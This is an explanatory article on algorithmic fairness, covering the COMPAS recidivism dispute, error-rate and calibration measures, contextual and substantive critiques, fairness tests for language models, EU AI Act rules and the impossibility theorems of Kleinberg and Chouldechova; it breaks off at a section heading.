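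Equalized odds also gives institutions a reason to collect better data about the groups they predict least accurately. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 10%, a score can identify 60% of reoffenders in one group but only 40% in another. Equalized odds limits the institution to 40% in both, so better data about the second group would let it identify more reoffenders in both groups. Similarly, a lender may otherwise decide that a small group is not worth the expense of studying, but under equalized odds, poor predictions for that group can limit what the lender earns from all its customers.

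Hardt and colleagues use mathematics, not observations of institutions, to derive this incentive to improve predictions. It should be strongest for a lender, which loses money when its predictions are worse. It should be weaker for a court, which has no profits to protect and whose wrongful detentions mostly harm the people detained. The incentive also requires a rule that covers both false positives and false negatives. If the rule covers only false positives, a developer can equalise the rates by making the score less informative.

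### What unequal errors cost

Chouldechova translated error rates into punishments. She considered a simple policy under which a court gives the maximum penalty, $t_{\max}$, to defendants with high scores and the minimum, $t_{\min}$, to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty for Black defendants then exceeds that for white defendants by

$$\Delta = (t_{\max} - t_{\min})(\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{white}})$$

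If defendants flagged as high risk served 12 months in jail and the others served none, then at the error rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who do not reoffend. Among defendants who do reoffend, the gap depends on the difference in false negative rates, and Black defendants would serve an average of 2.4 months more. Both gaps would arise even though flagged defendants of both races reoffend at similar rates.

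Chouldechova found that the gap persisted even among defendants with few prior offences, including those facing only misdemeanour charges. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

She then applied two hypothetical policies to the Broward County records, using sentence ranges adapted from Pennsylvania's guidelines. One was the all-or-nothing policy above, and the other lengthened the sentence slightly with each point of the score. Under both, Black defendants received longer average sentences at every level of offence except the most serious, where there were too few cases to tell.

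The argument applies only where a high score brings a penalty. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and in those cases a false positive may do little harm. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* cites the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who would make this the general practice, so that a high score led to support instead of jail. That would reduce the harm of unequal errors without equalising them, although Mayson acknowledges that institutions would resist it.

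Where penalties remain, Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be best to give up predictive parity and use a different cut-off for each group. Defenders of a common threshold would object that error rates can differ even under the same standard, because the distribution of risk differs between groups (infra-marginality). Her formula shows which group bears the burden, but not whether imposing it is unfair.

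### Belief, action and the ratio of errors

Law professor Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. Equal predictive accuracy helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what the judge should do, which also depends on the harm each mistake would cause.

One of her examples is a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful award of damages. An accurate belief about whether John punched Bill is therefore not enough to decide the verdict. In another example, a family finds a live bat in a house where a baby lives. The doctor thinks rabies very unlikely but still recommends treatment, since untreated rabies is fatal, and does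 not need a precise estimate of the risk to do so.

These examples show that calibration alone cannot make a decision fair. Calibration can still matter, because a judge who misjudges one group's risk may treat its members more harshly by mistake. Hellman accepts that unequal accuracy can be unfair, depending on whether it gives people better or worse treatment than they deserve.

She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, a measure she calls error ratio parity. The ratio is one way to express how an institution weighs the two mistakes. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A legal system that applied his ratio to white defendants but not to Black defendants would discriminate. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among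 Black defendants, and about 0.8 among white defendants.

COMPAS appears to have weighted wrongful release more heavily for one race and wrongful detention more heavily for the other. Hellman warns that this appearance can be misleading, because infra-marginality can produce the same pattern. She therefore treats an unequal ratio of the two mistakes across groups as a reason to investigate, especially when one of the groups has suffered discrimination.

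An investigation might find that the data are biased, or that they are accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison for that reason harms them again because of what someone else did to them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

The ratio has its own weakness, because it does not measure how many mistakes a tool makes. A tool that wrongly flags 10% and misses 20% in one group, but wrongly flags 30% and misses 60% in another, has the same ratio of error rates in both. If the base rates are equal, the second group suffers three times as many errors of each kind relative to its size, a difference that equalized odds would detect.

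Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, would count the effects on a whole minority community, including people whom a risk tool protects from crime. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that gives many well-prepared men poor grades. Less-prepared men who never took it might face less competition for jobs, but that would not make the exam fair to the men who did. The reply is convincing for exams but less so for violent crime, where the people who benefit avoid serious injury.

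### Three ways to count false positives

Statements about how often a tool wrongly flags people can refer to several different figures. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, express each as a separate question about bail. Applied to ProPublica's counts, three of them give these results:

| Measure | People in the denominator | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Everyone with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
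| False discovery rate | Everyone flagged | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | Everyone in the group | 21.8% | 14.2% |

The false positive rate matters to people who will not reoffend. A defendant who is sure she is one of them wants to know how likely the court is to misjudge her, which is what this rate measures.

The false discovery rate matters to people who have been flagged and to the judge who must decide how far to trust the flag. Equalising this rate across groups is the same as predictive parity. By this measure, COMPAS was slightly worse for white defendants.

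The share of the whole group wrongly flagged matters to a community that wants to know how many of its members a court mislabels. It also matters to someone who knows their group but not how they will behave. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who do not have the outcome:

$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = \text{FPR} \times (1 - \text{base rate})$$

Equalising one measure can make another unequal. If COMPAS had a false positive rate of 30% for both races, it would wrongly flag about 15% of all Black defendants and 18% of all white defendants, because a larger share of white defendants had no new arrest.

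Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy wrongly defines the false positive rate as the share of mistakes among people predicted to have the trait, which is the false discovery rate. Under that definition, ProPublica would have found almost no gap between groups.

All three figures concern harm from a wrongful flag. When a flag brings a benefit, such as a food subsidy, Rodolfa and colleagues advise paying more attention to false negatives, the people in need whom the programme misses.

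### Errors judged against an unreliable record

Error rates are reliable only if the recorded outcomes are accurate. Friedler and colleagues place equalized odds under the "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) worldview for this reason. Chouldechova raises the problem for COMPAS, citing FBI figures in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Some people recorded as having no new arrest had probably reoffended without getting caught.

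If police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another, an audit can find unequal false positive rates even when the true rates are equal. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 50 of whom reoffend, and a tool flags 40 of the reoffenders and 10 of the others in each group. The true false positive rate is 20% in both. Police then arrest 80% of group A's reoffenders but only 40% of group B's, whether or not the tool flagged them. Because reoffenders who aren't arrested are recorded as not reoffending, the recorded false positive rate is 30% for group A (18 of 60) and 43% for group B (34 of 80). If a court equalised the recorded rates, the true rates would become unequal.

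Calibration depends on the same records, so this objection is not a reason to prefer calibration. Hardt and colleagues advise institutions to choose reliable outcomes and to examine how they measure them. Hellman argues that a gap in errors is itself a reason to spend money on checking the data. In the example, such a check could uncover the difference in policing. But biased records can also hide a real gap, and then nothing would prompt a check.

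Even with accurate records, error rates can't always show whether a lender is discriminating, as Hardt and colleagues prove with two imagined lenders. One lender's score draws on something like the language people speak at home, which reveals their group but nothing further about whether they will repay. The other uses wealth, which directly affects repayment. Only the first seems to be profiling by race. But the scores, groups and outcomes have identical statistics in both cases, so any test that uses only those three things must produce the same result for both lenders. Hardt and colleagues therefore regard unequal error rates as grounds for closer scrutiny, not as proof of discrimination.

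### Whether separate thresholds are lawful

In the United States, the most direct way to equalise errors, setting a different threshold for each group, may be illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using "different cutoff scores" by race or sex on employment tests. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (Bent, 2020) cites a 2006 ruling against the city of Shreveport, Louisiana, which had separated civil service exam scores by race and sex. The ban does not cover bail, but public bodies must still respect the Constitution, and Hellman agrees with critics that racial thresholds would face strict scrutiny and probably fail.

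She defends a different use of race, which she calls separate tracks. Unstable housing, for example, might help predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A model could use housing only for white defendants, then apply the same risk threshold to everyone. Each person would get the most accurate estimate available, and fewer mistakes overall would tend to narrow the gap between groups.

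Her legal argument relies on cases in which courts allowed officials to use racial categories without applying strict scrutiny. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court in Texas allowed census questions about race, distinguishing between collecting information and using it. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), an appeals court accepted that police could look for Black men after a victim described the attacker as Black, because they were following a description and not a generalisation about a race. Neither case involved an algorithm. A model with racial tracks uses race to make decisions and relies on statistical patterns within each race, so a court could find that neither precedent applies.

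*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, supports Hellman's general approach. It argues that lawyers should ask whether a particular use of race discriminates at all before demanding the special justification that affirmative action requires.

The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion objects to guidelines that pressure employers to make decisions based on race. By the same reasoning, a rule requiring equal error rates could be open to challenge if employers could meet it only by setting a separate threshold for each race.

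## The view that each context needs its own definition

Some researchers conclude that nobody can choose a definition of fairness before knowing what a decision is for, what it does to people and where it takes place. Most arguments for equal error rates, for example, are based on courts, where someone wrongly flagged can go to jail. If being flagged meant getting a tutor or a rent subsidy instead, the people wrongly flagged would have little to complain about. On this view, calibration, demographic parity and equalized odds each suit some decisions, and their supporters are wrong only when they extend them to others.

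### One set of scores, two uses

Suppose one county used the COMPAS scores in ProPublica's file to detain every defendant with a medium or high score, while another released everyone and offered those same defendants help, such as drug treatment or housing. Both counties would flag the same people, but the first would harm those it detained needlessly, while the second would fail those who needed help and got none.

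| Use of the score | Harmful mistake | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | Flagging someone who has no new arrest (false positive) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Offer of help | Missing someone who has a new arrest (false negative) | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Black defendants are worse off in the first county, and white defendants in the second. An auditor who also judged the second county by the false positive rate would find a bias against Black defendants, even though white defendants in need were more likely to go without help there. The comparison is crude because it treats a new arrest as the sign that someone needed help.

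Whether women or men are worse off also depends on how a county uses the rating. A high-risk rating overstated women's risk compared with men's, so detaining people on that rating would be harsher on women. If the county offered help instead, the same rating would favor women, and if places ran short, some men at greater risk would miss out.

Deciding whom to help may also require a different prediction. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) gives the example of two students who are both likely to drop out of college, one because she is struggling and the other because he plans to start a company. Their risk is the same, but only the first has much use for extra teaching. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a proposal by Barabas and colleagues to study what causes a person's risk, and therefore what support would lower it.

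False positives can still do harm when an intervention is described as help. If a court orders a defendant into treatment and punishes missed appointments, an unnecessary referral starts to resemble detaining someone unnecessarily.

### Why a fairness method may not transfer

Programmers value code that works anywhere, and machine learning practitioners reinforce this by grouping problems by their form. They treat predicting reoffending, loan default and poor job performance as the same yes-or-no task. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, warn that fairness researchers also seek solutions that work anywhere. Many choose one definition of fairness and build it into a method for any model, and one group designed a "fair wrapper" to put around a user's existing model.

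Selbst and colleagues call the resulting mistake the portability trap. They compare it to the failure of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for a development project in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity. Fairness methods also depend on local conditions. The paper cites WYSIWYG and WAE, from the taxonomy of worldviews that co-authors Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had helped create, as assumptions that hold in some settings and fail in others. A system built on the right assumptions for one court may therefore be unsuitable in another county.

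The costs of mistakes differ between settings as well. An employer who uses software to screen résumés can correct a false positive at the interview, at the price of a little extra work, but a false negative ends the applicant's chances. In criminal justice, Selbst and colleagues would worry most about false positives, which keep people locked up. (One sentence in the paper ranks the résumé errors the other way round, but the explanation that follows shows that this is a slip.)

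A guarantee about a model can also fail because of the people who use it. A developer might promise that certain thresholds will keep the racial gap in detention below 5 points, but the promise no longer holds if judges follow the recommendations only some of the time, or override them more often for one race. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where introducing risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, Black and white defendants gained about equally, so the gap came from differences in how judges responded across counties, which an audit of the scores alone would not have detected.

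Selbst and colleagues add that whether a decision is legal often depends on the reason for it as well as its result. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for poor work usually does not. The outcome is the same, so a definition based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases.

### What each definition assumes people deserve

If the setting should determine the definition, someone has to match the two. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, offer a method based on equality of opportunity, the ideal that Roemer also developed. They write $D$ for the benefit a person deserves and $A$ for the benefit the person actually gets. The difference is the advantage that the model gives them:

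$$U = A - D$$

A model provides equal opportunity if equally deserving people are equally likely to receive each level of $U$, whatever their group. Different choices of $D$ and $A$ produce several familiar definitions of fairness.

| Definition | What a person deserves ($D$) | What a person gets ($A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The decision |
| Equalized odds | Whatever matches their recorded outcome | The decision |
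| Predictive parity, for flagged and unflagged people | Whatever matches their prediction | The recorded outcome |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | A correct or mistaken decision |

Someone who uses equalized odds assumes that everyone with the same recorded outcome is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues object that a record may reflect past injustice as well as a person's own conduct. Equal accuracy has a more basic flaw, because it treats helpful and harmful mistakes alike. For example, it counts overpaying an employee the same as underpaying one.

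The law sometimes bases what people deserve on a prediction, as predictive parity does, odd as that may seem. It punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash, because which of them crash is largely a matter of luck.

Heidari and colleagues also imagine an online course with a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to try again, so software predicts from each student's study habits whether the student is ready to take it. The prediction is only advice, and the benefit comes from passing. Predictive parity fits this case, since students of every race who receive a prediction of "pass" should be equally likely to pass.

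A bail hearing differs from the exam in both respects. The prediction itself can harm a defendant, because a high score may lead to detention. And unlike a drunk driver's risk, some of a defendant's risk may come from circumstances they did not choose, such as a parent's criminal record. Predictive parity is therefore hard to defend as equal opportunity in bail decisions, though its supporters can still argue that a judge needs to know what a score means.

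Heidari and colleagues trained models to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities to show how choosing the wrong definition of fairness could do harm. One model maximised the welfare of the worse-off group of neighbourhoods, and another followed an existing method for narrowing gaps in errors. The second nearly eliminated those gaps but left the disadvantaged neighbourhoods with much lower welfare. The researchers invented the formulas for welfare, so the exercise shows only that such harm is possible.

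In their framework, Heidari and colleagues identify the moral question as what people deserve. They leave the answer to the public and specialists in each field, and they expect reasonable people to disagree.

### What comparisons between groups leave out

When the setting itself is unjust, there may be no definition that suits it. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, imagines a risk tool that never makes a mistake. It would have equal error rates and perfect predictive parity, but it would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail because, he argues, past and present discrimination has exposed Black communities to conditions that increase crime. The court would be punishing people for the effects of that discrimination while appearing fair.

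Green calls an approach "formal" if it examines only the moment of decision. Under his alternative, "substantive" fairness, reformers first ask whether a gap between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If so, they should look for ways to reduce the gap before people face the decision, or to reduce the harm to those who do badly in it, and only then ask whether an algorithm would help. If neither problem exists, Green accepts the ordinary definitions of fairness.

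For bail, the first kind of reform includes better access to education and affordable housing, which can reduce crime. The second includes detaining fewer people. Green cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. He also cites research in which detention prevented crime in the short term but increased it later, with no net effect. Algorithms could still help, for example by finding people entitled to have their criminal records cleared.

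These reforms can't fully achieve what Green's title promises. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* points out that a prediction of who needs support will still have unequal error rates or poor calibration if the groups' base rates differ. The conflict remains, but its consequences are less serious when the prediction isn't used to jail anyone. Reforms such as new housing also take time, and judges have to decide current cases before they are in place.

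Narayanan objects to judging fairness by comparing groups at all. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, one could still ask whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not committed, or whether defendants can challenge a score they don't understand. These questions concern what a court owes every defendant, and showing that it treats groups equally does not answer them.

He reports a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extreme risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants who pose such a risk. Under the single-threshold argument, harm that great would mean a court should detain almost nobody because of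 a score, whatever their race.

Hiring software raises a similar problem. According to Narayanan, vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its product's scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested a video-interview tool called Retorio found that the same candidate scored much higher after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A tool like this could select women and men at equal rates and still base its scores on details unrelated to the job.

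Employers use these tools mainly for lower-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work, so low-income applicants bear most of the burden. Comparing only the applicants assessed by one tool cannot show this, because it leaves out the better-paid applicants who never have to use the tool.

Being unable to appeal a decision can be a greater wrong than any gap between groups. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal involving a system that falsely accused people of welfare fraud. Making false accusations equally common in every group would not have given anyone a way to contest them.

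These cases show that comparisons are not enough, but they can still be useful. Narayanan himself partly credits scrutiny of discrimination for changes to Facebook's ad targeting and to a British police tool that had raised concerns about its effect on people from poorer neighbourhoods. He would use fairness measures to detect possible problems in a larger system, not as targets for an algorithm to meet.

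### Assumptions that fail in India

Even a well-chosen measure needs suitable data, relevant groups and institutions that respond to bad results. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* that researchers often assume these are in place because they work in the West. Of 138 papers at a leading fairness conference in 2019 and 2020, only one engaged substantially with a non-Western setting. The team interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities, and examined how Indian organisations were using algorithms.

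The first assumption to fail in India was that data sets represent the population. About half of Indians had no internet access, and models best fitted the people who left the most digital traces, typically middle-class men. An audit of such data could find equal error rates for women and men even though the data left out most poor women.

The usual categories were also incomplete. American research concentrates on race and sex, but discrimination in India also follows religion and caste, a ranked social identity that people inherit. An audit by sex alone might miss discrimination against Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, or against Dalit women in particular. India also reserves some university places and public jobs for historically disadvantaged groups. A test that requires decisions to ignore caste would count this lawful policy as bias.

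In the United States, researchers could obtain data, journalists publicised failures and companies often responded. This helped lead to bans and moratoria on facial recognition. The Indian interviewees described fewer such checks. They said developers treated Indian users as subjects for intrusive experiments and gave them little recourse, while officials and the media welcomed AI with few questions. Publishing a fairness score has less effect where nobody can use it to force a change.

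The study relies on experts, most of them men, and does not measure how often any system made mistakes. It gives good reason to check assumptions before using a Western method in India, but it cannot show how much harm a particular method would do there.

### Language models

A bail tool has one main task, but a large language model may edit an email, rank job applicants and explain asylum law on the same day. Developers have often tested such models by changing the race or sex in a question and checking that the answer stays the same. This test is sensible for loan applications but poor for history, where ignoring race or sex can produce errors, as when Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis in February 2024.

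Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups identically. They built eight tests, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it does not. Four concern facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. The other four depend on values, such as whether a stereotype does more harm when it targets one group than another.

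In one legal question, a shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, and the model must say which headwear the shop may legally ban. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. A model that treated the two alike would get the law wrong and disadvantage Muslim women.

Wang and colleagues used two scores. Let $r$ be the number of times a model picks the right group when the groups differ, out of 1,000 questions, and let $f$ be the number of times it wrongly singles out a group when they do not:

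$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{r}{1000} \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{r}{r+f}$$

A model with 600 right answers and 200 false distinctions would score 0.6 on the first measure and 0.75 on the second. Random guessing scores about a third on both. Both scores are needed because a model could raise the first by drawing distinctions everywhere.

The team tested ten models between September and December 2024. Two of them, Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on existing fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but were no better at recognising differences.

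Wang and colleagues also added instructions that other researchers had designed to reduce bias, such as telling a model to ignore protected characteristics. In three of the larger models, these instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither sex was. Instructions to notice differences instead led models to draw distinctions where they should not.

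The factual tests provide firmer evidence than the tests about values, whose "right" answers are open to dispute. Someone who rejects affirmative action, for example, would disagree with the "right" answers in one of them. Half of the tests are explicitly about the United States, all use multiple-choice questions, and the results do not show which groups the models served worst. The models are two years old, and newer ones may do better.

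Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, conclude more broadly that no developer can make a general-purpose language model fair by the standard definitions. The simplest approach, removing race or sex from the data, fails because ordinary text contains many clues to such traits. Models can guess a writer's age, sex and location from what they post online. Deleting these clues also removes meaning. In the paper's example, a woman called Alice finds a trip to South America easy because of her Portuguese childhood. Removing the mention of Portugal also removes the hint that she went to Brazil and could speak the language.

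Definitions that compare groups have a different problem. Equalized odds needs a recorded outcome for each decision, but a task such as writing a polite email has no recorded correct answer. Even where outcomes exist, they differ by task and population. An auditor checking six characteristics for 20 uses of a model in each of 10 countries would have to make 1,200 comparisons, before considering any subgroups.

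Anthis and colleagues add that fairness "does not compose", meaning that a system built from fair parts can be unfair. For example, two AI screening steps might each pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women when used alone. If both pass the same 50 men, but the second passes only the 50 women the first rejects, an employer that requires applicants to pass both will interview 50 men and no women.

Search raises a problem that earlier definitions did not cover. A fair search engine might give similar websites similar exposure. But a chatbot that explains how to roast coffee, using information from those sites, may send visitors to none of them. This is a case of levelling down, because the sites have equal exposure only in the sense that none of them gets any.

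On this view, a whole model cannot be certified as fair, but a particular use of it can still be tested. For example, an employer that screens résumés with a language model can compare selection rates across groups or, if it has good records, error rates. Anthis and colleagues recommend this kind of testing in context and clearer standards for developers' responsibilities.

### Fairness hacking

If every context needs its own definition, an institution can claim that its context calls for whichever definition makes it look fairest. Critics call this fairness hacking, after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and publishes only the one that gives a significant result. An institution with five definitions, ten thresholds and four ways of grouping people has 200 comparisons to choose from. The recidivism prediction tool COMPAS, for example, looks nearly fair by one measure and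 heavily skewed by another.

Narayanan describes vendors of hiring tools that gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding tests of whether their products worked at all. This does not prove that any vendor switched measures to hide a bad result, but it shows how vendors can benefit from choosing what to test. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for the related risk that an audit lends authority to an unequal policy, which they think can happen without any intent to deceive.

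One reply is that institutions are not free to choose any definition they like just because the right choice depends on context. Heidari and colleagues argue that reasonable disagreement does not make every definition equally acceptable in a given case. A county that detains people on the basis of a score has to explain why false positives should not count, and it cannot do so just by saying that its context is different. The need to explain constrains an institution only if someone outside it can demand an answer.

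Fixing one definition for everybody would not end the problem, because an institution could still choose the outcome, the threshold and the groups. Under the four-fifths rule, an employer can pass separate checks for race and sex while selecting Black women at a much lower rate than white men. However, a fixed rule makes it harder to change measures after seeing the results.

Other replies concern procedure. Ragnedda and Ruiu would require an audit to record who chose the system's objective, which alternatives they considered and why they trusted any stand-in for the real goal. They would also give affected communities a say in that objective before anyone uses the system. In Livingston's *Q&A* (2026), the information systems researcher Jing Tian proposes that each organisation set common rules for monitoring, documentation and human approval, and let teams adapt them to their own decisions.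 Her example is an emergency department, where a doctor may want the same criteria for everyone, a patient advocate may want priority for underserved communities, and an administrator may want to treat as many people as possible.

Tian's rules could stop one team from quietly picking a convenient measure, but they would not stop an organisation whose leaders wanted that measure. Narayanan thinks such choices belong to democratic politics. He cites Amazon's same-day delivery service. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the areas it covered. He argues that scholars can supply a definition of fairness to justify a gap of almost any size, but the public has to decide how much of this gap Amazon should fix.

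### Who chooses in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves much of the choice of fairness definition to the companies that develop AI systems. The Act imposes extra duties for high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and some decisions about public benefits. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

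Article 10 of the EU AI Act partly reflects the contextual view. It requires data that suit the system's purpose and the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. But it does not name demographic parity, equalized odds or any other fairness measure, and it sets no maximum gap between groups. Developers could not check many subgroups for bias without sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, and the article allows them to process such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

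The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, which is due to provide more detail. Companies will not have to follow it, but if the EU lists the finished standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers. In December 2026 the standard was still a draft, so the presumption did not yet apply.

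The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Ragnedda and Ruiu report that a political agreement later postponed them while work on standards and guidance continues. Existing European laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, identify the groups affected and plan for redress. Some public bodies already choose a fairness measure themselves, as Amsterdam did for a model that flagged welfare applications. The Act encourages organisations to involve the affected groups "where appropriate" but does not require it in every case, so a developer could choose the measure and an agency could accept it without consulting anyone the system will be used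 to assess.

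## Whether the definitions can be satisfied together

The two sides of the COMPAS dispute used different definitions of fairness, and no realistic score can satisfy both when base rates differ between groups. This limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies to human judges as much as to software.

### The theorem and its two exceptions

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines scores that estimate each person's probability of an outcome. It considers calibration within each group and two "balance" conditions, which require both groups to have the same average score among people who go on to have the outcome and the same average score among people who do not. The balance conditions extend equalized odds from yes-or-no decisions to scores.

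"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proved that a score can meet all three conditions in only two situations. One is perfect prediction, where everyone gets a score of 0% or 100% and every score is right. The other is when the groups have equal base rates, where giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions.

The proof is short. In a group with base rate $p$, calibration makes the average score equal $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. Then

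$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad \text{or} \quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

This is a straight line for each group. Balance requires both groups to have the same $x$ and the same $y$, so the point $(x, y)$ must lie on both lines. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conflict disappears.

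Suppose, for instance, that the base rates are 50% and 30%, and that people who reoffend have an average score of 60% in both groups. People who do not reoffend must then average 40% in the first group and 17% in the second. The algebra is not specific to race or crime, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the same problem would arise with a medical test for carriers of a disease if more women than men were carriers.

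When base rates are equal, the definitions can be satisfied together, but the resulting score may not be useful. A tool that gives every defendant the same score, for example, doesn't help a court distinguish between them. A more informative score may fail the balance conditions, as in Hedden's coin example. If people with identical records must also get identical scores, deciding whether an informative fair score exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of its kind for a computer.

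### From base rates to false positives

Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no flags. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. This is the figure that predictive parity equalises. For each correct flag there are, on average, $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

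$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the first fraction can differ, and it depends only on the base rate. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
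| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The number of wrong flags rises in proportion to the number of correct ones. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more of both. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged. Changing the threshold does not remove this difference, because the formula holds at every threshold.

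Chouldechova describes three ways to tune a tool, each of which leaves one measure unequal between groups. The table shows one, in which the false positive rates are unequal. A developer could instead keep the predictive value at 60% and lower group A's false positive rate to 17% to match group B's, but the tool would flag only 129 of group A's 500 reoffenders instead of 300. Raising group B's false positive rate to 40% is impossible at that predictive value, since 280 wrong flags would need 420 correct ones and the group has only 300 reoffenders. For Broward County, Chouldechova estimated that matching the false positive rates by lowering the higher one would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%.

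The remaining option is to let predictive values differ. If the tool wrongly flagged 280 people in group B and still flagged 180 reoffenders, both groups would have error rates of 40%. But only 39% of flagged people in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A. The tool would also mislabel 160 more people in group B.

A tool that never flags anyone wrongly is a small exception, since few predictions about people are that certain. Its false positive rate is zero in every group. If it also misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, it satisfies both predictive parity and equalized odds without being perfect.

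### The same conflict in the 1970s

Psychologists had faced this problem in debates about educational and employment tests, according to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018). Anne Cleary had called a test fair if its predictions of later performance were not systematically too high or too low for any group, which resembles calibration. Robert Thorndike proposed instead that each group's share of places should match its share of the people who would succeed. The tool in the table above happens to meet Thorndike's standard, since it flags as many people in each group as reoffend, 500 in group A and 300 in group B.

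Richard Darlington expressed both ideas as correlations between the test score $X$, later performance $Y$ and a "culture variable" $C$, which marks the group:

$$\text{Cleary: } r_{CX} = \frac{r_{CY}}{r_{XY}} \qquad \text{Thorndike: } r_{CX} = r_{CY}$$

Both definitions can hold only if $r_{XY}=1$, meaning the test predicts performance perfectly, or $r_{CY}=0$, meaning performance is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later.

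### Demographic parity and equalized odds

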